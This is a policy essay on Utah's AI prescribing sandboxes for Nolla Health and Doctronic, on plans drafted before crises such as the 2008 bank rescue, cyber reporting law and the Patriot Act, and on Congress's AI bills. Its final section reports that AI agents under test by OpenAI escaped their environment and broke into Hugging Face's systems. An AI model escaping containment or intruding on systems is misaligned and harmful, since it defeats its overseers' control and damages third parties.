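Nolla Health, a start-up, uses AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. Doctors must approve every prescription at first, and the company needs the state's written permission to loosen that supervision. Nolla launched on 5 October 2026 in a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends or changes a rule for one firm, for a limited time, in exchange for supervision and data. The ordinary rule still applies to everyone else, so a mistake affects fewer people than it would under a change like the EU's 2026 amendment, which postponed duties for every company that sells high-risk AI.

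### How Utah's agreements work

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can make an agreement only if the head of the agency that enforces the relevant rule also signs. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Only the legislature or that agency can change the rule for everyone.

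The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists several kinds of relief, including exemptions, capped penalties and time to correct a violation before the state punishes it. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Patients can still sue. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output, selling patients' data or implying that Utah endorses the product.

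An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The relief therefore ends after three years at most, as under a sunset clause, unless Utah has changed the underlying rule by then. The office can cancel an agreement at any time, for any reason. Companies report to the office every month, and the office reports to the legislature every year.

### From 100 patients to a monthly sample

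A Nolla patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can choose only from a short list of low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects. The app must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

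Doctronic's AI has a simpler task because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose, but some of the about 190 drugs on its list are much more dangerous.

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose acne and start treatment | Renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| First stage | Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A doctor approves every renewal, for the first 250 in each drug group |
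| Second stage | AI prescribes for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | AI renews, and a doctor reviews the decision soon afterwards |
| Third stage | Doctors review at least 10% of prescriptions each month | Doctors review a random sample of about 10% |

News reports differ on Nolla's later stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The table follows the state's account and the company's, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes.

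To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also show that the AI never missed a "hard stop", a rule requiring it to block or refer a patient. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't start before 28 December 2026. If the company misses a target, it stays at its current stage. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

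### Early results from prescription renewals

Doctronic's pilot went live in January 2026. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk in the cases where doctors and the AI disagreed. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

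The state later published five months of results. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to doctors. Doctors agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, and the figure rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed the cases. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate, so almost 9% of all requests went to a doctor unnecessarily, which is reasonable for a trial designed to be cautious.

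Before these results, Utah officials had cited company data showing over 99% agreement, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is a reason to be wary of what companies report before launch. How a pilot's terms define agreement also matters, since Doctronic's 91% would miss Nolla's 95% target but its 97% would meet it.

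Utah plans to have companies compare how often AI disagrees with doctors and how often doctors disagree with one another. This is a better test than a fixed percentage because some cases have no single right answer.

### What 100 patients can show

Suppose that doctors find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 cases. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If each case independently has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

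*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 2.95% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The next table shows how likely a trial is to include at least one serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in 100 cases | Chance of at least one in 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 300 |
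| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

The first two stages can therefore catch an AI system that makes serious errors in one case in 100, but they will probably miss a system that makes them in one case in 1,000. If 50,000 people used that system, about 50 would get a seriously wrong prescription.

These calculations assume that the reviewers notice every error, which they won't. They are also about errors, while one of Nolla's conditions is about harm. In the first stage, two doctors check each prescription before the patient gets it, so the absence of serious harm shows that the AI and the doctors are safe together. The state learns more about the AI alone from the number of serious mistakes the doctors corrected.

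Such a small group also gives only a rough test of the 95% target. If doctors agree with the AI in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. An AI system with a true rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If experts had checked all of them and found no serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.03%. But that bound would apply only to patients who resemble those in the test and only to the version tested, and AI companies replace their models often.

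Random sampling in the third stage won't reliably find rare errors either. If 3 of 3,000 prescriptions in a month were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time. Nolla's doctors must also review every case involving a side effect or a referral, which should catch many of the errors that patients notice.

For acne creams, this is probably good enough. The likely harms are irritated skin or a few months of the wrong treatment, and most patients can stop using the cream. It is much less reassuring for Doctronic, whose drug list includes blood thinners. A patient who keeps taking one when they shouldn't could bleed to death, so even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high.

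Utah has improved the Doctronic agreement in this respect. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 renewals. Spread evenly over ten drug groups, that would have meant 25 cases per group, and a clean record would have left an upper bound of about 11% on each group's error rate. Each group now needs 250 renewals, which lowers the bound to 1.2%.

### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

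Medical and consumer groups opposed the Doctronic pilot from the start. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike". The consumer group Public Citizen said the programme "perverts medical practice", in a statement cited by Worst Pills, Best Pills.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, because they feared that the AI would authorise refills without proper clinical oversight. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also complained that the board had written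 its letter outside a public meeting. Their reply answered the board's fear well for the first phase, but that fear applied mainly to the later phases.

Two weeks later, the state accepted many of the specific criticisms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. Those patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

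The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, from the list. The medical board has a working group that examines new proposals, and the Nolla contract banned liability waivers from the beginning. Utah made these corrections within months, without a new law. But it acted largely under pressure from doctors who objected publicly, rather than because of a benchmark in the agreement.

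The office rejected one of the critics' main demands, that the AI have access to a patient's full medical record. Doctronic can see which drugs a patient has collected from pharmacies, but not necessarily their blood tests or a recent diagnosis. The office argued that telehealth doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs with similarly little information, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. Doctronic would instead have to recommend that patients share their records or see a doctor by video, and ask those who declined both why.

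The memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic treats. It also cites the data the pilot will produce as a reason to accept the remaining risk. That data could help future patients and lawmakers, but the patients in the pilot bear the risk. Exposing them to it is easier to defend if they understand that they are in an experiment and can easily reach a doctor instead.

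State officials also point out that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name and that companies must have insurance or their own funds to cover harm caused by AI. These requirements help injured patients get compensation, but they prevent injuries only to the extent that they make companies more careful.

It is also unclear whether the pilots comply with federal law, which Utah can't waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether only human physicians may prescribe such drugs. Scholars raised a similar question about Doctronic under federal misbranding laws, which require a licensed practitioner to prescribe, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah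 AI prescription pilot*. Utah says its agreements affect only state rules. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots therefore depend on the FDA not changing its mind.

### Evidence from other sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox, for financial firms, in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that hadn't entered, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

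The authority chose which firms to admit, and it may have picked those that would have done well anyway. The researchers tried to allow for this by using the fact that firms entered in successive groups. Part of their explanation for the benefits is that investors learned more about a firm from its admission. This may help firms raise money, but investors can treat admission as a mark of quality before the tests have produced any results, which is a reason for Utah to forbid claims of endorsement. The study measures benefits to firms, not whether customers lost money or received bad advice, so it provides little evidence on whether sandboxes are safe.

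Utah's own sandbox for legal services, which the state's Supreme Court opened in 2020, provides somewhat better evidence on safety. It lets firms offer legal help in ways the ordinary rules forbid, and it collects complaints of harm, which have been few compared with the number of services. But clients may never realise that they got poor legal advice, just as patients may never realise that an AI system renewed a drug a doctor would have stopped.

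Arizona, Texas and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. In that time, a firm could gain millions of customers who depended on its exemption, which would make the exemption much harder to end. Utah's three-year limit is more likely to force a decision while the pilots are still small.

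## Plans written before the crisis: the 2008 bank rescue and US cyber law

Utah could start its AI pilots quickly because the legislature had already given officials the power to suspend rules. Officials preparing for a crisis often lack such power and have little chance of getting it until the crisis comes, but they can work out in advance what to ask for. In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a confidential bank rescue plan that became the basis of a law within six months. In March 2020, a public commission proposed making companies report serious cyberattacks. Congress passed a law requiring this two years later, but the requirement still hadn't taken effect in November 2026.

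### The "Break the Glass" memo

By early 2008, American banks were losing money on mortgages and on securities built from them. In March the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, financed its sale to a rival. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, wanted plans in case things got worse. Two of his advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan and revised it more than a dozen times. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took them to present it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, in April.

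Under the plan, the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, refinance risky home loans with a government guarantee, or buy stakes in the banks (Swagel 2009). Swagel and Kashkari envisioned a fund of $500 billion, about twice what outside economists expected American financial institutions to lose on mortgage securities. The fund had to be larger than the losses because a bank that sells an asset at its fair value gets cash but doesn't add to its capital, the money of its own that can absorb losses.

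Paulson preferred buying assets, which private managers would look after while taxpayers took any loss or gain. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that he disliked government ownership of banks on principle. A blog post, *Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013), reproduces excerpts from the memo, which the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin had obtained. In them, Kashkari and Swagel warn that buying assets would do nothing for homeowners without a companion programme, and that there was "no guarantee banks will resume lending". Both points became common complaints about the rescue.

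The Treasury didn't take the plan to Congress. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would approve such a fund. Jester and colleagues add that a refusal might have started the panic the plan was meant to stop.

The Treasury did get one set of standby powers that summer. In July, investors lost confidence in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed mortgage companies with about $5 trillion in liabilities. Paulson asked Congress to let the Treasury lend to them and buy their shares, and to let their regulator take control of them. He hoped the powers would reassure investors enough that he would never have to use them. Congress passed the law in 17 days, and the government took over both companies 39 days later. Congress acted on a problem that investors could already see, but the Treasury didn't think it would act on a forecast.

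### The request for $700 billion

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, a huge insurer. It could act this quickly because it had a dormant power, one created in advance for use only when a stated condition is met. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, trace this power to a 1932 statute that allowed emergency lending in "unusual and exigent circumstances". But the Federal Reserve could only lend, so the Treasury needed a new law to put capital into banks.

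On 17 September, Treasury staff returned to the options from the spring, and three days later they sent Congress a three-page proposal. It asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets over two years, and would have barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's decisions. A Treasury spokeswoman told Forbes that the department had simply wanted "a really large number". Swagel later called the sparse text a communications mistake. The Treasury had five months to draft a fuller bill in private, with the oversight provisions that Congress was bound to demand, but apparently didn't.

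The House of Representatives rejected a negotiated version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day. After the Senate passed an amended bill, the House approved it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed it immediately. Congress had added an inspector general, audits and its own oversight panel, and it released only half the money at first.

Waiting for the emergency also meant that, to get the votes, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress in public that the financial system was close to collapse. Swagel thinks this must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending by families and firms that autumn, though he can't say how much.

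### How broad wording let the Treasury change its plan

Paulson had argued for weeks that the government should buy assets, but ten days after the law passed he offered to buy stakes in banks instead.

The asset purchases proved very hard to organise. Banks held more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security, each backed by a different pool of loans, and the Treasury needed auctions to find fair prices. Swagel expected the first auction in December, for perhaps a few hundred million dollars, with later auctions reaching $5 billion to $10 billion a month. He and his colleagues thought the programme needed to buy at least $200 billion to make a difference. At the later pace, that would have taken 20 to 40 months.

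Investing capital in banks was faster than the planned auctions and supported more lending per dollar. Jester and colleagues estimate that each dollar invested in a bank supported $8 to $12 of lending, so $250 billion could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Treasury staff finished the terms in four days. On 13 October the heads of the nine largest banks agreed to take the money, and the government guaranteed bank debt the same day. In November Paulson cancelled the auctions. The interest rate that banks charged one another for one-month loans fell from about 3.5 percentage points above a nearly risk-free rate to 1 point above it, though the investments were not the only cause, because the debt guarantee was also in place.

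The switch was legal because of a clause that wasn't in the original proposal, which covered only mortgage-related assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*. The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* also defines a troubled asset as "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury Secretary finds necessary for market stability. The Secretary has to consult the Federal Reserve's chairman and notify Congress in writing. Jester and colleagues doubted the asset plan from the start, so they had wanted the law to be broad.

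| Option in the April memo | In the October law? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy mortgage assets | Yes, as the main purpose | Treasury cancelled the auctions in November 2008 |
| Insure mortgage assets | Yes, in a separate section | Treasury guaranteed part of a pool of Citigroup's assets |
| Buy stakes in banks | Only through the broad definition | About $245 billion invested |
| Refinance home loans | Changes to an existing programme | Lenders had refinanced few loans by mid-2009 |

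The memo was nearly the same as the September request, and Sorkin told Marketplace (2009) that it "is TARP", the Troubled Asset Relief Program that the law created. But the part of the rescue that helped most was an option Paulson had disliked, on terms that his staff wrote in October. The memo was useful mainly because it covered more than one remedy, so officials had already considered the alternative when their first choice failed.

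Swagel denies that the asset plan was a bait and switch. He writes that Paulson did intend to buy assets, and that no House Republican would have voted for a request to buy stakes in banks. His account is convincing for 20 September but less so for 3 October, when the House passed the plan. Jester and colleagues report that Paulson had told Bush before the second House vote that a capital programme would probably be necessary. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *August Oversight Report* (2009) also dates Paulson's change of mind to before the signing. The House therefore voted for a plan that Paulson already expected to replace with one the House would probably have rejected.

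The Treasury soon stretched the clause further. In December 2008 it agreed to lend money from the fund to General Motors and Chrysler, about a week after a separate rescue for carmakers had failed in the Senate. The clause's broad wording, which had allowed officials to correct a mistake, also allowed them to aid carmakers after Congress had declined to do so.

Homeowners did badly, as the memo had warned. Congress had created a programme in July to refinance their loans, but lenders would not reduce what borrowers owed. The bank programme made an overall profit for taxpayers but was still deeply unpopular. An essay from Brookings argues that the officials in charge treated fairness as a distraction from stopping the panic, and that the resulting distrust led politicians to impose angry, hastily written restrictions on them. Kashkari and Swagel had identified the political problem in April,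 but nobody prepared an adequate answer to it.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks. The name comes from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had rival teams argue for different policies towards the Soviet Union. Four of the fourteen commissioners were sitting members of Congress, including the co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher.

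The commission published its report on 11 March 2020, with 82 recommendations. It then released draft legislation for more than 50 proposals, which made many of them more complete off-the-shelf proposals than the Treasury memo. Its members also knew they wanted to use the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year, giving it the kind of scheduled policy window that Kingdon described. About 25 of the recommendations went into the next act, which became law on 1 January 2021, less than ten months after the report. The best known created a National Cyber Director in the White House.

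Carrying out the recommendations took longer. After the commission closed, its staff continued to track them under the name CSC 2.0. In 2024 they rated 48% of the original recommendations as fully implemented and another 32% as close. A year later, the fully implemented share had fallen to 35%. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations once rated complete had lost that status, largely because the Trump administration had cut staff and budgets at agencies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

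Some of the commission's proposals made little progress even with legislative text ready. It wanted each chamber of Congress to have a single cybersecurity committee, which would have taken power from the many committees that share responsibility for the subject. It also wanted a national data privacy law, which Congress had failed for years to pass.

### Cyber incident reporting: two years to a law, and more than four to a rule

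The commission had recommended a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report serious attacks. In December 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had put malicious code into an update of network software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers, whom the United States identified as Russian intelligence, got into at least nine federal agencies. FireEye had discovered the operation after being hacked itself, and no general federal law required it to tell the government.

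In May 2021, criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It contacted the FBI but not CISA, and CISA's acting director told senators he didn't think the company would have contacted his agency if the FBI hadn't brought it in. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration used an existing emergency power to require pipeline operators to report incidents within 12 hours.

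A law covering every critical industry took much longer, even with two focusing events and a published proposal. One Senate bill would have required companies to report incidents within 24 hours and allowed daily fines of up to 0.5% of a company's annual revenue. Businesses objected that firms often don't know what has happened after a day. A rival bill would have given them 72 hours. Negotiators failed to get a compromise into the defence act in December 2021, and Congress passed it only in March 2022, shortly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of cyberattacks on the United States.

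The law gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't report, but the daily fines were dropped.

Those deadlines don't bind anyone until CISA finishes a rule defining which companies and incidents the law covers. Congress allowed two years for a proposed rule and 18 months more for the final one. CISA proposed its rule in spring 2024, roughly on time, and estimated that it would cover more than 316,000 organisations. Many of them thought the rule was far too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino (2026),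 in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that it was still under review on 10 November, almost 56 months after the law passed.

Companies had one more chance to influence the rule during that review, as the law firm Wiley told clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). He oversaw much of the White House's cyber policy, in a job that exists because of the Solarium Commission.

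Duplicate reporting is a real problem. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents already in force, run by 22 agencies, and a company in the middle of an attack shouldn't have to fill in several forms about it. But Congress could have avoided most of the delay by making the duty to report start within months for obvious cases, such as large power companies, and leaving CISA to settle the difficult ones later. California wrote the duty to report AI incidents into SB 53 itself, and that duty took effect three months after the governor signed the bill.

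### A secret memo and a public set of bills

| | Bank rescue | Cyber incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared text | Confidential ten-page memo | Published recommendation and draft legislation |
| From plan to law | Under 6 months | 2 years |
| From crisis to law | 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy | 10 months after the Colonial Pipeline attack |
| From law to first effect | 10 days | More than 4½ years, and not yet in force |

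Keeping the bank plan secret made sense because a leaked proposal for a $500 billion rescue could have caused a run on the banks. But it meant that legislators first saw the idea during the panic, with a few days to decide. Publishing the cyber proposals gave Congress time to examine them and gave several members a personal interest in getting them passed. Opponents also had time to respond, and business groups used it to get longer deadlines and lighter penalties, though some of those changes probably improved the law.

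The bank rescue moved faster mostly because the Treasury was offering cheap capital, which banks wanted. It needed only their agreement, and one standard contract could serve thousands of them. CISA, by contrast, has to impose a duty on hundreds of thousands of organisations that would mostly prefer to avoid it. It must consult them first, and a court can strike down a careless rule. Congress also wrote the 2008 law for speed, letting the Treasury hire staff directly and making clear that writing procedures shouldn't delay the start of the programme.

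Chatham House concludes from 2008 that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions. The cyber case fits this conclusion. The pipeline order took three weeks because an agency already had the power to act and an industry to regulate, while the general reporting law required CISA to build a system almost from nothing. A draft bill that leaves the hard definitions to an agency is only partly prepared. Before the attack, the reporting law's drafters could also have written a proposed rule and argued with industry about who should be covered, instead of leaving that argument to the four years after the law passed.

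### Success stories and forgotten plans

Neither case shows how often preparation works, because hardly anyone writes about the plans that governments didn't use. Suppose experts prepare 200 plans and governments adopt 10 of them, along with 40 policies improvised in emergencies. A historian who studied only those 50 policies would find that a fifth came from prepared plans, but couldn't tell that 95% of the prepared plans were never adopted, or whether improvised ideas were adopted more often.

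For several months in 2008 conditions seemed to be improving, and if the improvement had lasted, Kashkari and Swagel's Treasury memo would probably have stayed unused and unknown to the public. People know about it because the crisis came and Sorkin was writing a book.

Some unused plans become famous, usually because the failure to use them was a scandal. In 2016, staff at the US National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for responding to a dangerous new disease, with questions for officials to ask at each stage. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it against COVID-19. Although the playbook was ready and the pandemic was a far larger shock than the Colonial Pipeline attack, Chatham House judges that the pandemic produced few or no lasting international mechanisms for handling similar threats.

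The Solarium Commission provides better evidence than the memo because it published its whole list beforehand, so anyone can count the failures. About 30% of its recommendations entered the first defence act after its report, which is a high rate for a government commission. But the commission was unusual because Congress had asked for its advice and four of its members could vote on the result. CSC 2.0 isn't independent of the commission whose recommendations it grades, although its figures are more believable because it reported a sharp fall in 2025. Measuring how much the draft text helped would require comparing similar proposals with and without it, which is difficult because the commission presumably drafted bills first for the ideas it thought Congress would accept.

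Preparing plans in advance might be worthwhile even if few of them succeed, because a few officials working for two months cost almost nothing next to a $700 billion programme. Preparation also helps bad policies pass, which is a stronger reason for caution than a low success rate.

### The Patriot Act

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft of new surveillance and police powers within eight days. The Patriot Act became law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks, with one vote against it in the Senate. Much of the act came from earlier proposals, including many of its provisions on surveillance and money laundering, though there is no agreed figure for the share. The Clinton administration had sought wider wiretapping powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but Congress removed most of them from the 1996 anti-terrorism law. In 2000 the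 Clinton administration also proposed extending the rules for tracing telephone calls to the internet. The act's long section on money laundering drew on bills that had been before Congress in 2000 and 2001. Joe Biden, then a senator, claimed that the Bush administration's draft "was my bill" from 1995, but this was an exaggeration, because the 2001 act went well beyond his.

An old proposal can still be a good one. Rules written for telephones did need updating for email, and the money-laundering bills had been through committee. The problem was the powers that Congress had already considered and refused. For example, section 213 lets police search a home and tell the owner later. The Senate had put a similar power in a 1999 bill about methamphetamine, but Congress left it out of the version it enacted in 2000. Congress then passed section 213 in 2001 as part of a law against terrorism.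 In the 2013 financial year, police and prosecutors made 11,129 requests under this power, of which 51 concerned terrorism and more than 9,000 concerned drugs. The attacks had made it very difficult for legislators to raise the objections of 2000, even though those objections hadn't been resolved.

Posner and Vermeule think that critics exaggerate the panic. Congress made substantial changes to the administration's draft, as it did to the Treasury's three pages in 2008. They also argue that in a serious emergency legislators have no real choice but to give the executive sweeping powers, because the public demands action and nobody else has the information to act. If they are right, people need to raise objections to a draft before the emergency, which favours publishing proposals early, as the Solarium Commission did, except where publication would cause harm.

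Congress's one safeguard was a sunset clause on 16 of the act's surveillance provisions, which were due to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was section 215, which the government used to collect records of almost all Americans' telephone calls. The public learned of this in 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. A federal oversight board found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and an appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised it. Because section 215 was due to expire a few weeks later, Congress had to decide what to do about it, and that June it ended the bulk collection. Section 213, which had no sunset clause, is still in force.

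## The US Congress and AI after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Congress has responded much more slowly to escaping AI models than it did to the September 11 attacks, after which it passed the Patriot Act in 45 days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. By 4 December, 136 days later, members of Congress had made three serious proposals on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none of them.

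### From July to December

The first bills came out within two days of OpenAI's announcement. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner introduced one to create a framework for testing frontier models before release. On 23 July *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on House legislation that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act that day with four colleagues. The act contains such a power and would also require safety reports, audits and incident reports from leading developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that shouldn't stay secret.

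In August another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add language on containing AI models and to hold a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

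The pressure grew in September. On the 8th a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The next day Lehane wrote for OpenAI that "the AI policy window is open, for now". He wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules, even imperfect ones, before it adjourned, and to apply them only to the few companies building the most capable models. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and suggested that states could converge on common rules for Congress to adopt later.

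On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a kill-switch bill the following week. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Congress had no timetable for voting on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy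 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

Hawley then held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents in OpenAI's test had taken part in the break-in (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley argued that developers should pay for any damage their systems cause.

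Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it didn't require evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to stop. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

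Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They published a discussion draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

### How much of the text existed before July

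Most of the FRONTIER Act predated the incident. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan agreed after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. In early June the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Some of its transparency rules copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. The draft also reused several earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), including one that would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The draft's private "independent verification organizations" have the same name as those in California's SB 813, which dates from February 2025.

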